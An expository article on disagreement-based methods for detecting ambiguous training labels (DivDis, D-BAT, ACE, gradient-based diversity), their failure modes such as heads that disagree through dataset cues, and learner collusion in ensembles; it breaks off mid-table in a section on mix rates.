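# Failure modes of disagreement-based ambiguity detectors

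## How disagreement between classifiers is used to detect an ambiguous concept

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Sometimes the examples fit more than one idea of what the labels mean. A disagreement-based ambiguity detector looks for this by training several classifiers that all reproduce the given labels, while pushing them towards different predictions on new, unlabelled inputs. If the classifiers differ on an input, the method treats the labels as having left the intended meaning open there. A person can then look at those inputs and say which meaning was right.

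The problem of ambiguous training labels is older than the methods for detecting it. A well-known and probably invented story describes a neural network trained to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were all taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, uses the story to distinguish two tasks. The first is to find the exact boundary of a concept by asking a person about borderline cases. A program that had learned brightness would show the user pictures of middling brightness, be told "not a tank" each time, and only refine its brightness threshold. The second, harder task is to notice that the labels could have meant something else. One approach the article suggests is to block the concept already learned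 and see whether training finds another.

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, recreates the tank story with real photographs. They fine-tuned an image model on tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light. The model separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on pictures where brightness was less closely tied to the presence of tanks. Their software then produced another classifier that fitted the same labels, and picked out the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers differed most. Two of these pictures were enough to show a person that one classifier tracked brightness and the other tracked tanks. The post gives no algorithm or accuracy figures, so it illustrates the idea but is only weak evidence for it.

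### Digits and vehicles

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a data set of images that each stack a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. In the 50,000 training images, a 0 always sits above a car and a 1 always sits above a truck. If the zero-and-car images are labeled 0 and the one-and-truck images are labeled 1, it is impossible to tell from the training images whether the labels mean the digit or the vehicle.

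| Image | Among the training images? | Label if the digit counts | Label if the vehicle counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above a car | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 above a truck | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 above a truck | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 above a car | no | 1 | 0 |

The source data are the labelled training images. The intended concept is the property the labeller meant to convey, and a rival concept is any other property that predicts the source labels equally or nearly as well. If the labeller meant the vehicle, the digit is the rival. Concept ambiguity occurs when two or more concepts fit the source data but give different answers on new inputs. The most extreme form, complete correlation, applies here. The concepts agree on every source image, so more labelled images of the same kind can never distinguish them. In milder cases the source data contains a few exceptions, such as a handful of zeros above trucks,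 and their labels give some information about what the labeller meant.

The mixed pairs in the lower half of the table appear only in the unlabelled target set, the new inputs on which the methods train classifiers to disagree. The mix rate is the share of that set on which the concepts give different labels. If all four kinds of image are equally common, the mix rate is 0.5. Some papers instead report a "spurious ratio", which is one minus the mix rate when there are two concepts.

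*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the ambiguity formally. It starts from a hypothesis class, in practice the set of functions that a given architecture, pretraining and training procedure can reach. It then keeps the functions whose expected error on the source distribution is at most some small number ε, and counts any two of these as the same if they give identical outputs on every input in the target set. For the digit and vehicle images, at least two distinct functions remain, along with a great many others. For example, a function that follows the digit on the familiar pairs and outputs 1 on everything else also fits the source labels perfectly, though nobody would have had it in mind when labelling. The set contains every way of fitting the labels, and human concepts are only a small part of it.

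Label noise and novelty can also produce disagreement and are easy to confuse with concept ambiguity. Label noise means that labels are wrong, or that they vary because the input itself does not determine the class, as with a scrawl that could be a 0 or a 1. Novelty means that an input is unlike the source data, whether or not the candidate concepts conflict on it. For example, a 0 above a car photographed at night may be novel, but its label is 0 under both concepts. A 0 above a truck is also novel, and the concepts conflict on its label.

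### Why ordinary training finds only the digit

Shah and colleagues trained four widely used image networks on this data, then shuffled either the digit half or the vehicle half of the test images. They measured performance by AUC, where 1.0 is a perfect ranking of the two classes and 0.5 is chance. Every network stayed at 1.0 when the vehicles were shuffled, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were. The vehicle half was learnable, since one of the same architectures reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on it alone. The result illustrates simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions, even to the exclusion of more complex features that predict just as well. For their synthetic data, Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify optimally with that feature.

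The loss function explains why a network that learns the digit first may learn little about the vehicle. Suppose a network computes a score s for an image and converts it to a probability p that the label is 1. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is p − y, where y is the true label. Early in training, p is close to 0.5, so every image has a strong effect on the weights. Using the digit lowers the loss fastest, since a 1 has ink in the middle and a 0 does not. Once the digit has brought the probability of the correct label to 0.99, the derivative is only 0.01 in size, so training barely changes the weights that connect to the vehicle.

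Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, also attributes the bias to vanishing gradients and reran the task with a small four-layer network. Swapping the digits while keeping the labels gave an error of nearly 100 percent, and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not make the network use the vehicle either. Yunis then blocked the directions that the network had already learned. After each full round of training, Yunis took the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix (its top singular vectors), restarted from fresh weights, and removed any component along those directions from later updates. After many rounds the networks depended heavily on the vehicle, and swapping vehicles produced errors above 70 percent, so this architecture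 could learn to use the vehicle. The blocking procedure needs no unlabelled target set, but Yunis found that it fails on larger networks.

Shah and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which one input coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, a second has one class in the middle and the other at both ends, and the rest are noise. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, the learned weight on the first coordinate exceeds the weight on the second by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of input coordinates. The weight on the second coordinate barely changes from its starting value.

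The preference can also be understood in terms of compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the data's description given that rule. With more data, a complicated rule can give a shorter total description, because the mistakes of a crude rule add up. Under complete correlation, the digit rule makes no mistakes on the source data, so adding more of that data doesn't favor a more complicated rule. Networks can also rely on a simple feature that does make mistakes. In one of Shah and colleagues' synthetic data sets, networks relied solely on a feature with 95 percent predictive power, although 49 more complex features each predicted the label perfectly.

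An ordinary ensemble, several networks trained independently from different random starting weights, has this problem too, because the same bias acts on every member. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data with one simple but noisy feature and several complex but perfect ones. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75 percent accuracy because their members misclassified the same inputs. When all the features were equally simple, networks with different random starts picked different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15 and 20 percent. A digit is much simpler than a vehicle, so ten independently trained networks would be expected to label a 0 above a truck as 0. Their agreement would be no evidence that the labeller meant the digit.

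### DivDis: heads with independent predictions

To obtain a vehicle classifier, training therefore has to penalize a second digit classifier. The methods below train several classifiers, called heads, on the same labels, often with all but the last layer of the network shared. They add a disagreement loss, a training term that rewards differences between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled target set.

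DivDis, short for Diversify and Disambiguate, is the method of Lee and colleagues. At each training step it takes a batch of source images and a batch of target images. On the source batch every head minimises its cross-entropy. On the target batch the method estimates how often each combination of predictions occurs and compares that joint distribution with what independent heads would produce. The difference is the mutual information,

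MI(f₁, f₂) = KL( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂) ),

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two heads' predictions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

If a target set has equal numbers of the four kinds of image, and one head follows the digit while the other follows the vehicle, each of the four combinations of predictions occurs a quarter of the time and the mutual information is zero. If both heads follow the digit, only two combinations occur and the mutual information is log 2, about 0.69. It is also log 2 if one head outputs the exact opposite of the other. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because two such opposite heads disagree on every image while relying on the same feature.

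Zero mutual information is possible without a second concept, however. A head that outputs 1 on every target image is independent of any other head. DivDis therefore adds an optional term that keeps each head's overall proportions of labels close to an assumed distribution p(y), often the one in the source data. The full objective is

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ),

with CE for the cross-entropy on source data and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set by the user. On a two-dimensional toy problem the heads at first fitted the labels in the same way. After about a hundred steps the mutual information began to fall and their boundaries moved apart. On the digit and vehicle images the selected head reached over 75 percent accuracy on target images labelled by vehicle. Standard training, and two methods meant for milder correlations, did no better than chance.

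### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) at about the same time. It trains whole models one after another. A first model h₁ learns from the source data in the ordinary way, which usually yields the simple concept. With h₁ held fixed, a second model h₂ minimises its own source loss plus α times an agreement penalty, summed over the target inputs x:

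A(x) = −log[ p₁(0|x) p₂(1|x) + p₁(1|x) p₂(0|x) ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models give different labels if each draws its label independently from its predicted probabilities. Suppose h₁ gives label 0 a probability of 0.99. If h₂ does the same, the expression is about 0.02 and the penalty is about 3.9. If h₂ instead gives label 1 a probability of 0.99, the penalty drops to about 0.02. Unlike mutual information, this penalty is computed separately for each input, and it favors disagreement on all of them.

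The true target labels are unknown, so the error of h₁ on the target set cannot be measured. But if some function is right on both the source and the target data, that error can be no larger than the greatest possible disagreement, on the target set, between h₁ and any function that fits the source data perfectly. Training h₂ to disagree with h₁ as much as possible is an attempt to find this upper bound.

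Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that the method finds a second concept in an idealised setting with two binary features, c and s. Both features match the label on all source data, and the first model outputs c. The target inputs in the proof are those where c and s differ. The second model must disagree with the first on these inputs, so it outputs 0 when c = 1 and s = 0, and 1 when c = 0 and s = 1. Together with the source labels, these outputs make the second model equal to s. They stress that the proof depends on target data in which the features occur in different combinations.

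Pagliardini and colleagues found training both models at once unstable, and it can miss the simplest solution. On digits and vehicles, with the vehicle again as the correct answer, their sequential procedure raised the better model's accuracy from chance (50.0 percent) to 73.3 percent. This was still well below the 95.4 percent that a different and larger network reached from the vehicles alone. The second model had learned only part of the vehicle concept, or had learned it mixed with something else.

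### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

A target set normally also includes ordinary zero-and-car images, on which neither concept gives the heads a reason to disagree. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies the pressure to disagree only to the inputs where the heads already differ most. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) is patent pending, and Aligned AI, the company of two of the paper's authors, partly funded the work.

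With two heads there are two ways to disagree: head 1 outputs 0 and head 2 outputs 1, or the reverse. For every target input ACE multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance of each pattern. It then selects the k inputs with the highest chance of the pattern (0, 1), here called T₀₁, and the k inputs with the highest chance of (1, 0), called T₁₀. On these it trains the heads as if the pattern were the true label:

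(1/k) Σ over T₀₁ of [ −log p₁(0|x) − log p₂(1|x) ] + (1/k) Σ over T₁₀ of [ −log p₁(1|x) − log p₂(0|x) ].

The method adds this term, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary cross-entropy of both heads on the source data. It leaves all other target inputs out of the disagreement loss for that step and selects again with each batch. The number k depends on a lower bound that the user sets on the mix rate. With 64 target images in a batch and a bound of 0.5 split evenly over the two patterns, k is 16. During training, the bound rises gradually from zero to the chosen value.

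The procedure amplifies small differences. If head 2 leans slightly towards the vehicle, a few zeros above trucks will rank near the top of T₀₁, and training on them strengthens the lean. The loss rewards confident predictions, so it also discourages boundaries that run through a cluster of similar images. Daniels and colleagues argue that this favours separate concepts over blends of them, assuming that human concepts tend to divide the data where few inputs lie. DivDis does not push the heads towards confident predictions on target images, since two heads that output a probability of 0.5 on every target image have zero mutual information.

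The losses also suit different target sets. DivDis suits sets where the concepts are independent, D-BAT suits sets where the concepts conflict on every input, and ACE suits sets with any mix rate at or above its bound.

### Flagging inputs and choosing a head

Once the heads differ, their predictions have two uses. The simpler is to flag inputs. In DivDis, the user can sort the target set by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, and examine the top of the list. In the digits and vehicles example, the top should consist of images with a zero above a truck or a one above a car. Pagliardini and colleagues instead average the models' probabilities. If one model confidently outputs 0 and another 1, the average is close to 0.5, so the ensemble is uncertain.

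On photographs from classes absent from the source data, most of the top probabilities from D-BAT ensembles were below 0.7, while ordinary ensembles often gave probabilities above 0.9. This is evidence that disagreement can indicate that an input is unfamiliar. The experiment included no pair of rival concepts, so it does not show whether disagreement can distinguish a conflict between concepts from unfamiliarity.

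The other use is head selection, which means choosing the head that has learned the intended concept, usually with a few labelled target examples. Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the most disputed inputs and keep the head that gets most of them right. Their default is 16 labels, but one was enough on images pairing a digit with a vehicle. A 0 above a truck with the label 1 shows that the digit is not the intended concept, whereas a 0 above a car would not have helped the user choose. Another method is to inspect which part of a source image each head relies on, which takes no target labels but requires someone who knows which part should matter. Oracle selection chooses the best head or setting using test labels, which a real user would not have.

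### False alarms, false reassurance and what the alarm assumes

Disagreement between heads can mislead in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the heads disagree although no rival concept is involved. For example, two heads might both follow the digit but differ on blurred images because the loss pushed them to disagree somewhere. This wastes a person's time and may lead them to choose the wrong head. False reassurance occurs when the heads agree although a rival concept remains possible. If the target set happened to contain only zeros above cars and ones above trucks, a digit head and a vehicle head would agree on every image. The check would then report no ambiguity, even though the heads would disagree on a later image of a 0 above a truck.

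The first requirement for treating disagreement as a warning is an unlabelled target set that contains inputs on which the concepts conflict and that is obtained before the classifier goes into use. Yunis objects to disagreement methods because the conditions of later use may not be known in advance. The target set need not match those conditions exactly. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the target set with frogs, cats and other subjects, D-BAT's accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3 to 58.0 percent, which was still above chance.

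The hypothesis class matters as much, because the network must be able to learn both the intended concept and its rival from its starting point, with the data and training it gets. The worst-case argument for D-BAT rests on the assumption that some available function is correct on both source and target data. The number of heads is also a limit, since two heads can represent at most two concepts.

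A third condition is that learning another concept must be the easiest way for the heads to lower the disagreement loss. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling source inputs from target inputs is easier than learning a different feature. A head can then keep its old concept on the source data and contradict the other head on the target data. Daniels and colleagues list a similar weakness for ACE, whose heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

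Treating disagreement as a sign of ambiguity also assumes that the source labels are mostly right and that the disputed inputs have definite answers under each concept. A person must also be able to tell the concepts apart. This is easy for an image of a truck under a zero, but people may find the intended concept hard to judge in other cases, and then the person asked to resolve the disagreement may not have a reliable answer.

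## Classifiers that disagree without having learned different concepts

The disagreement losses of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE depend only on the heads' outputs on the target images, not on the features behind those outputs. If a head can change its target outputs without losing accuracy on the source labels, that change can lower the loss even if the head has not learned a different concept. Two artificial heads for the digit and vehicle images show how this can happen.

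### A head that detects the data set

Suppose every vehicle appears in daylight in the source data and in the dark in the target set, where the four pairings of digit and vehicle are equally common. If the first head classifies images by the digit, a second head could agree with it on daylight images and give the opposite answer on dark ones. This second head is a dataset detector, because the only thing it uses besides the digit is the difference between source and target images.

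| Image | Data set | Digit head | Dataset detector | True vehicle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above a car, day | source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 above a truck, day | source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 above a car, night | target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 above a truck, night | target | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 above a truck, night | target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 above a car, night | target | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The dataset detector fits every source label and disagrees with the digit head on every target image. If both heads give their predictions a probability of 0.99, the D-BAT penalty is about 0.02 per target image, close to its minimum of zero. A true vehicle head agrees with the digit head on half of the target images, and each of these has a penalty of 3.92, so its average penalty is 1.97. The dataset detector therefore has a much lower loss, even though it carries no information about cars or trucks.

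A person who looks at the disputed images learns only that they are unfamiliar, because the heads disagree on all of them, including ordinary zeros above cars. Labelling some of them may not help. If the vehicle is the intended concept, the digit head is right on the matching pairs and the dataset detector is right on the mixed pairs. Each scores 50 percent, so the choice between them is nearly random. If the user happens to label only mixed pairs, the dataset detector gets them all right and is selected. It will then label a car under a zero at night as a truck.

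D-BAT's theorem avoids this problem because its target inputs differ from the source inputs only in that the two features do not match. To recognise a mismatched pair, a head has to recognise the vehicle as well as the digit. Reversing the digit's label on mismatched pairs also gives exactly the vehicle's label. In that setting, the dataset detector and the vehicle concept are therefore the same function. The two differ once the target set has some other distinguishing mark, such as darkness or a different camera, and that mark may be much easier to learn than the vehicle.

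### A head that flips on an irrelevant property

DivDis would reject this dataset detector, because Lee and colleagues chose a loss that penalises exact opposites as heavily as identical heads. But the loss also penalises two real concepts that always conflict on the target set, since they are exact opposites there too. Pagliardini and colleagues give an example with points in a plane, where the first classifier has a horizontal boundary and the second concept has a vertical one. Minimising mutual information selects a diagonal boundary instead, which corresponds to neither concept.

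The protection also applies only to heads that reverse the digit's label everywhere or almost everywhere. Suppose half of the target images show the vehicle at night, equally often for each pairing of digit and vehicle, while the source images are still all in daylight. The second head again predicts the digit's label in daylight images and the opposite label in night images.

| Target images | Share | Digit head | Flip head |
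|---|---|---|---|
| 0, day | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, night | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, day | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, night | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

Each combination of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is zero. The flip head also fits every source label and outputs each label half of the time, which satisfies the optional term on label proportions. The whole DivDis objective is therefore at its minimum. The mutual information can be low even if the property isn't present in exactly half of the target set. If 30 percent of the images were taken at night, it would be about 0.08, compared with 0.69 for two identical heads.

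The two heads now disagree only on night-time images, whatever the digit and vehicle. Both output 0 for a zero above a truck in daylight, the kind of image that would have revealed the ambiguity. The detector therefore wrongly flags darkness as a source of ambiguity and misses the ambiguity in the mixed pairs.

The next table compares four possible second heads on a target set with equal numbers of the four pairings. The D-BAT and ACE figures are for predictions made with probability 0.99, and the mutual information figures are for predictions made with probability 1. The ACE figures are also for a batch of 64 images, with 16 selected for each pattern of disagreement.

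| Second head | D-BAT penalty | Mutual information | ACE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the digit head | 3.92 | 0.69 | 9.23 |
| True vehicle head | 1.97 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Dataset detector | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Flip head | 1.97 | 0 | 0.04 |

The flip head ties with the true vehicle head on all three losses. No loss that uses only the frequency of each pair of outputs would break the tie, because these frequencies are identical for the two heads.

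Daniels and colleagues prove that ACE gives the true pair of concepts the lowest possible loss whenever the user's bound on the mix rate holds. They add that this property is necessary but not sufficient for finding the concepts, since other pairs of heads may reach the same minimum. Ordinary training without a disagreement term also gives the true pair the lowest possible loss.

### Whether real networks learn such differences

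The artificial heads show which solutions the losses allow, but the solution that training produces depends on which way of disagreeing is easiest to learn. The flip head outputs 1 when either the digit is a 1 or the picture is dark, but not both. A single linear layer cannot compute this from separate features for digit and darkness. Freezing the shared features may therefore give some protection, unless they already contain the combination. DivDis also trains the shared layers, and D-BAT trains whole networks, so neither has this restriction.

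Pagliardini and colleagues report signs of the problem in practice. The weight α on their agreement penalty ranged from 1 down to one millionth, and larger networks needed smaller weights. They explain that a large network can overfit the target images and "find shortcuts to disagree" without using different features on the source images. They also tried to do without a target set by searching for small changes to source inputs that make two models disagree. This worked for points in a plane but not for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, where a tiny change that produces disagreement is usually easy to find.

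In their experiments with ACE, Daniels and colleagues found that choosing D-BAT models by total validation loss, which includes the disagreement term, gave extremely poor results on one data set, probably because the models had overfitted that term. They concede that ACE's classifiers can also disagree on unrelated features, and they consider this more likely in a task on falsified measurements, where the whole unlabelled set is harder than the labelled one.

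There is also good evidence that networks often do learn a different concept. Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on images in which each digit had its own colour, then tested them on digits in random colours. Ordinary training reached 12.3 percent accuracy and D-BAT reached 90.2 percent. A model that had only learned to contradict the colour classifier could not have scored so well. The target images showed the same digits as the source images and differed mainly in how colour and shape were combined. In a harder version, the target set contained only digits absent from the source, which gave the second model another way to recognise target images. D-BAT still reached 90.1 percent.

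Other pairings of images were less robust. On images that pair a digit with a coat or a dress, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 89.0 percent when other garments replaced the coats and dresses in the target set. The same kind of change removed about two thirds of D-BAT's gain over chance on cars and trucks. This fits the explanation that a classifier uses the shortcut when the second feature is hard to learn. But the replacement pictures, of frogs and cats, also contain less information about the difference between cars and trucks, which could explain some or all of the loss.

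On tissue images from a hospital absent from the source data, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3 to 93.1 percent with a large network. Pagliardini and colleagues set α, the weight on the disagreement loss, to one millionth, based on accuracy on labelled validation images. A small weight can evidently help where a large one would do harm, but they relied on labels to choose it, rather than on the disagreement loss alone.

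Inspecting the heads on source images is a more direct check. Lee and colleagues mapped the regions that influenced two DivDis heads on one randomly chosen image containing a digit and a vehicle. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, although both gave the same label. A dataset detector or a flip head should fail this check, because on source images it relies on the digit just as the first head does. A single image is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and the check requires features that occupy separate parts of the image.

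### Learner collusion

Research on ordinary ensembles has examined more closely how networks produce meaningless differences. An ensemble usually averages its members' predictions, and the members can be trained either independently or jointly, on the error of that average. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Joint training did worse for all eight network designs tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1 percent accuracy when trained independently and 62.7 percent when trained jointly.

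Their explanation starts from an old identity for squared error. If M members predict f₁, …, f_M, their average is f̄ and the correct value is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − y)² − (1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)².

The error of an ensemble equals the average error of its members minus their diversity, meaning their spread around the ensemble's prediction. Joint training minimises the ensemble's error, which doesn't change if the members' average error and their diversity rise by the same amount.

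Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 9. The average member error is 1, the diversity is 0 and the ensemble error is 1. Then add 5 to one prediction and subtract 5 from the other, giving 14 and 4. The average is still 9, so the ensemble error is still 1. The average member error rises to (16 + 36)/2 = 26, and the diversity rises to 25, although the ensemble contains no new information. Jeffares and colleagues call it learner collusion when members shift their outputs in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average.

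To study the effect, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles to minimize the average member error minus β times the diversity. A β of 0 gives independent training, and a β of 1 gives joint training. In the example, the shifts raise this objective by 25(1 − β), which is 12.5 when β is 0.5, 2.5 when β is 0.9, and 0 when β is 1. When β is above 1, the shifts lower the objective, and larger shifts lower it further. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective then has no lower bound for a broad class of losses.

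They looked for three signs of collusion in ensembles of small networks on four regression data sets. Diversity stayed low for most values of β and rose sharply as β approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They then removed each member's constant offset, which is the average difference between its predictions and the ensemble's. This leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, yet at β = 1 it typically removed about half of the diversity. Finally, they dropped 20, 40 or 60 percent of the members at random. This greatly reduced accuracy near β = 1, where the remaining members no longer cancelled each other's shifts, and had little effect elsewhere.

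In separate image classification experiments, jointly trained ensembles showed a larger gap between training and test loss. But on one regression data set, about Facebook posts, diversity rose sharply while test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature carried nearly all the useful information, so the ensemble had little to gain from real diversity. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that an ensemble's members differ in meaningful ways.

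Joint training of an ensemble uses labelled data and scores only the average prediction, so members' errors can cancel out. In DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, by contrast, every head has its own loss on the source labels, and the pressure to differ applies to unlabelled images. The experiments on learner collusion are therefore evidence about a related mechanism, not a test of these three methods. They do show that networks can meet a demand for diversity with something as crude as a constant offset. When the target images are unlabelled, training cannot penalise such an arbitrary difference as an error.

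### Confident predictions and gaps in the data

ACE's pressure towards confident predictions is one possible remedy. It should favour human concepts over blends if the boundaries between those concepts run through regions with little data. Daniels and colleagues base that assumption on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that very different learners arrive at the same categories because the structure of the world favours them.

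Classifiers can disagree because they blend the same features in different proportions. When Lee and colleagues used DivDis to train 20 linear heads on points in a plane, the boundaries covered the whole range that fitted the source labels, and most of them mixed the two coordinates. A preference for sparse regions would favour boundaries that lie in gaps between groups of points, if such gaps exist. Daniels and colleagues created such gaps in their version of this test by replacing evenly spread points with four tight clusters.

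But the flip head meets the same standard. Pictures taken at noon and at midnight also form separate groups, with few pictures in between, so a head can reverse its answer in that gap and still be confident about every picture. The remedy would help more if the pictures covered every stage of dusk, because a brightness threshold would then cut through a dense region.

ACE's selection step could also worsen the problem, because it would amplify a slight initial difference in how the classifiers respond to darkness as readily as one in how they respond to vehicles. Daniels and colleagues mention a similar risk in their review of self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions and may reinforce its mistakes.

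### Restricting heads to natural variation

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, compare what models are sensitive to instead of what they output on target images. For each source image x they compute every model's input gradient ∇f(x), which lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For every pair of models they add the penalty

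cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. In that case small random changes to the pixels move the two outputs independently, to a first approximation.

Penalizing parallel gradients rules out a simple copy on the source images, which both artificial heads need. Near a daylight image, the flip head is the same function as the digit head, so their gradients are parallel and the penalty is at its maximum of 1. But two models can have perpendicular gradients without having learned different concepts. Suppose an image has two coordinates, a and b, and b is zero in every natural photograph. The functions a + b and a − b have perpendicular gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), but give identical answers on every photograph. Real images have thousands of pixels and occupy only a small part of the space of possible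 pixel grids, so there are many directions like b.

Teney and colleagues therefore estimate from unlabelled images the directions in which natural images vary, which together form what they call the data manifold. They then add a second penalty,

‖P(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²,

where P projects the gradient onto those directions. In the example P turns (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 0), so both models incur a penalty of 1. If they drop the useless coordinate, their gradients become parallel. To satisfy both penalties, one model has to find another feature that varies in real images.

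Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small images, each of which predicts the label in the training data. For each of the four kinds of image, they measured the best model's accuracy, then averaged the results. Ordinary training scored 62.5 percent, and eight models trained with only the gradient penalty scored 63.0 percent. Each of those eight models depended on one or a few pixels, which Teney and colleagues liken to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that fool a classifier. Adding the manifold penalty raised the score to 76.2 percent. They then trained each model further without the penalties, using only the parts of the images it already relied on most, and the score rose to 84.8 percent. Training directly on each test condition scored 85.5 percent.

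| Data | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty only | With manifold constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-image collages | 62.5% | 63.0% | 76.2% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 68.4% | 74.6% | 76.3–81.6% |
| Questions about photographs, rarer answers | 66.5% | 67.1% | 72.5% |

The gains on the other two tasks suggest that the constraint also matters outside artificial data, although the gradient penalty alone achieved much of the improvement on tissue images. All the figures assume oracle selection of the best model. For the collages, Teney and colleagues estimated the manifold from the training and test images together, so the estimate covered all the new combinations.

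Two models can have perpendicular gradients along natural directions and still learn the same concept. One could use the upper half of a digit and the other the lower half. They would then agree about every zero above a truck, wrongly suggesting that the image is unambiguous. Teney and colleagues found that training more models produced more finely divided features. They also warn against training a shared feature extractor with the gradient penalty, because the extractor could store copies of the same feature in separate channels.

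Pagliardini and colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier method by Teney that used gradient penalties without the manifold constraint. They tested it with two heads on images that pair an easy digit with a harder one. With settings that kept accuracy high, it learned very little about the harder digit, whereas D-BAT learned both. The earlier method had used up to 96 heads, so a test with two may understate what it can do.

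### Making source and target look alike

A third remedy directly targets the dataset detector. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising the distance between the network's internal representations of the source and target sets, a standard technique for adapting a model to new conditions. The penalty pushes the two distributions together. If the representation no longer encodes darkness, a head cannot use darkness to decide when to reverse its answer. Daniels and colleagues propose this as future work and report no experiment.

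But real ambiguity also makes the source and target sets differ. Suppose two heads share a representation and the penalty makes its distribution identical on source and target. If each head errs on 1 percent of source images, they can disagree on at most 2 percent of them and, because the distributions are identical, on at most 2 percent of target images. A perfect match therefore removes nearly all disagreement, whatever its cause. To match on the digit and vehicle images, the representation would have to discard the information that some target pairs are mixed, for instance by dropping the vehicle. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly point out that, with coloured digits, a classifier that uses only colour works the same way in both sets but hasn't learned the second feature, shape.

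Separate networks avoid this conflict, since one representation could keep only the digit and the other only the vehicle. Each would have the same distribution in both sets, because every digit and every vehicle is equally common in both. But the distributions would also match for a network that stored only the flip head's answer, because its zeros and ones are equally common in both sets. A moderate penalty might still help when darkness affects every target image and only a few pairs are mixed, since darkness would then account for most of the distance. The user would have to choose the penalty's strength without knowing how much of the distance comes from the concepts.

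When the user can name the irrelevant property, a simpler defence is to vary it in the source data. Both artificial heads depend on darkness being absent from that data. If the user darkens some source photographs and keeps their labels, a head that reverses its answer in the dark will misclassify them, and the ordinary source loss will penalise the shortcut. This requires no target labels, but the heads can still use properties the user has not thought of.

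## Digit and vehicle pairs when the concepts conflict too rarely or too often

A digit head and a vehicle head disagree on exactly the mixed pairs, so the share of target images on which they disagree equals the mix rate. But the disagreement losses reward a particular amount of disagreement regardless of the mix rate. On a target set with equal numbers of each label, DivDis rewards disagreement on half of the images and D-BAT on all of them. If the mix rate differs from the rewarded share, a head can lower its loss by mislabelling some target images, even when the target set has no telltale mark such as darkness.

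Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). They describe a target set by its spurious ratio, and a spurious ratio of 0.25 is a mix rate of 0.75. Lee and colleagues instead use "mix ratio" to describe the make-up of the source data.

| Term | Data it describes | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
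|---|---|---|---|
| Mix rate | target set | the concepts never conflict | the concepts always conflict |
| Spurious ratio | here, the target set | the concepts always conflict | the concepts never conflict |
| "Mix ratio" in the DivDis paper | source data | complete correlation | same distribution as the target set |

Lee and colleagues vary the mix ratio by changing how many exceptions the labelled images contain. They keep the target set the same, with digits and vehicles uncorrelated (a mix rate of about 0.5).

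### Points in a square

Benoit and colleagues begin with points in a square, where the coordinates x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1. The intended concept is whether a point lies in the right half, and the rival is whether it lies in the lower half. The source data come from only two quadrants.

| Quadrant | In the source data? | Label if the right half counts (intended) | Label if the lower half counts (rival) |
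|---|---|---|---|
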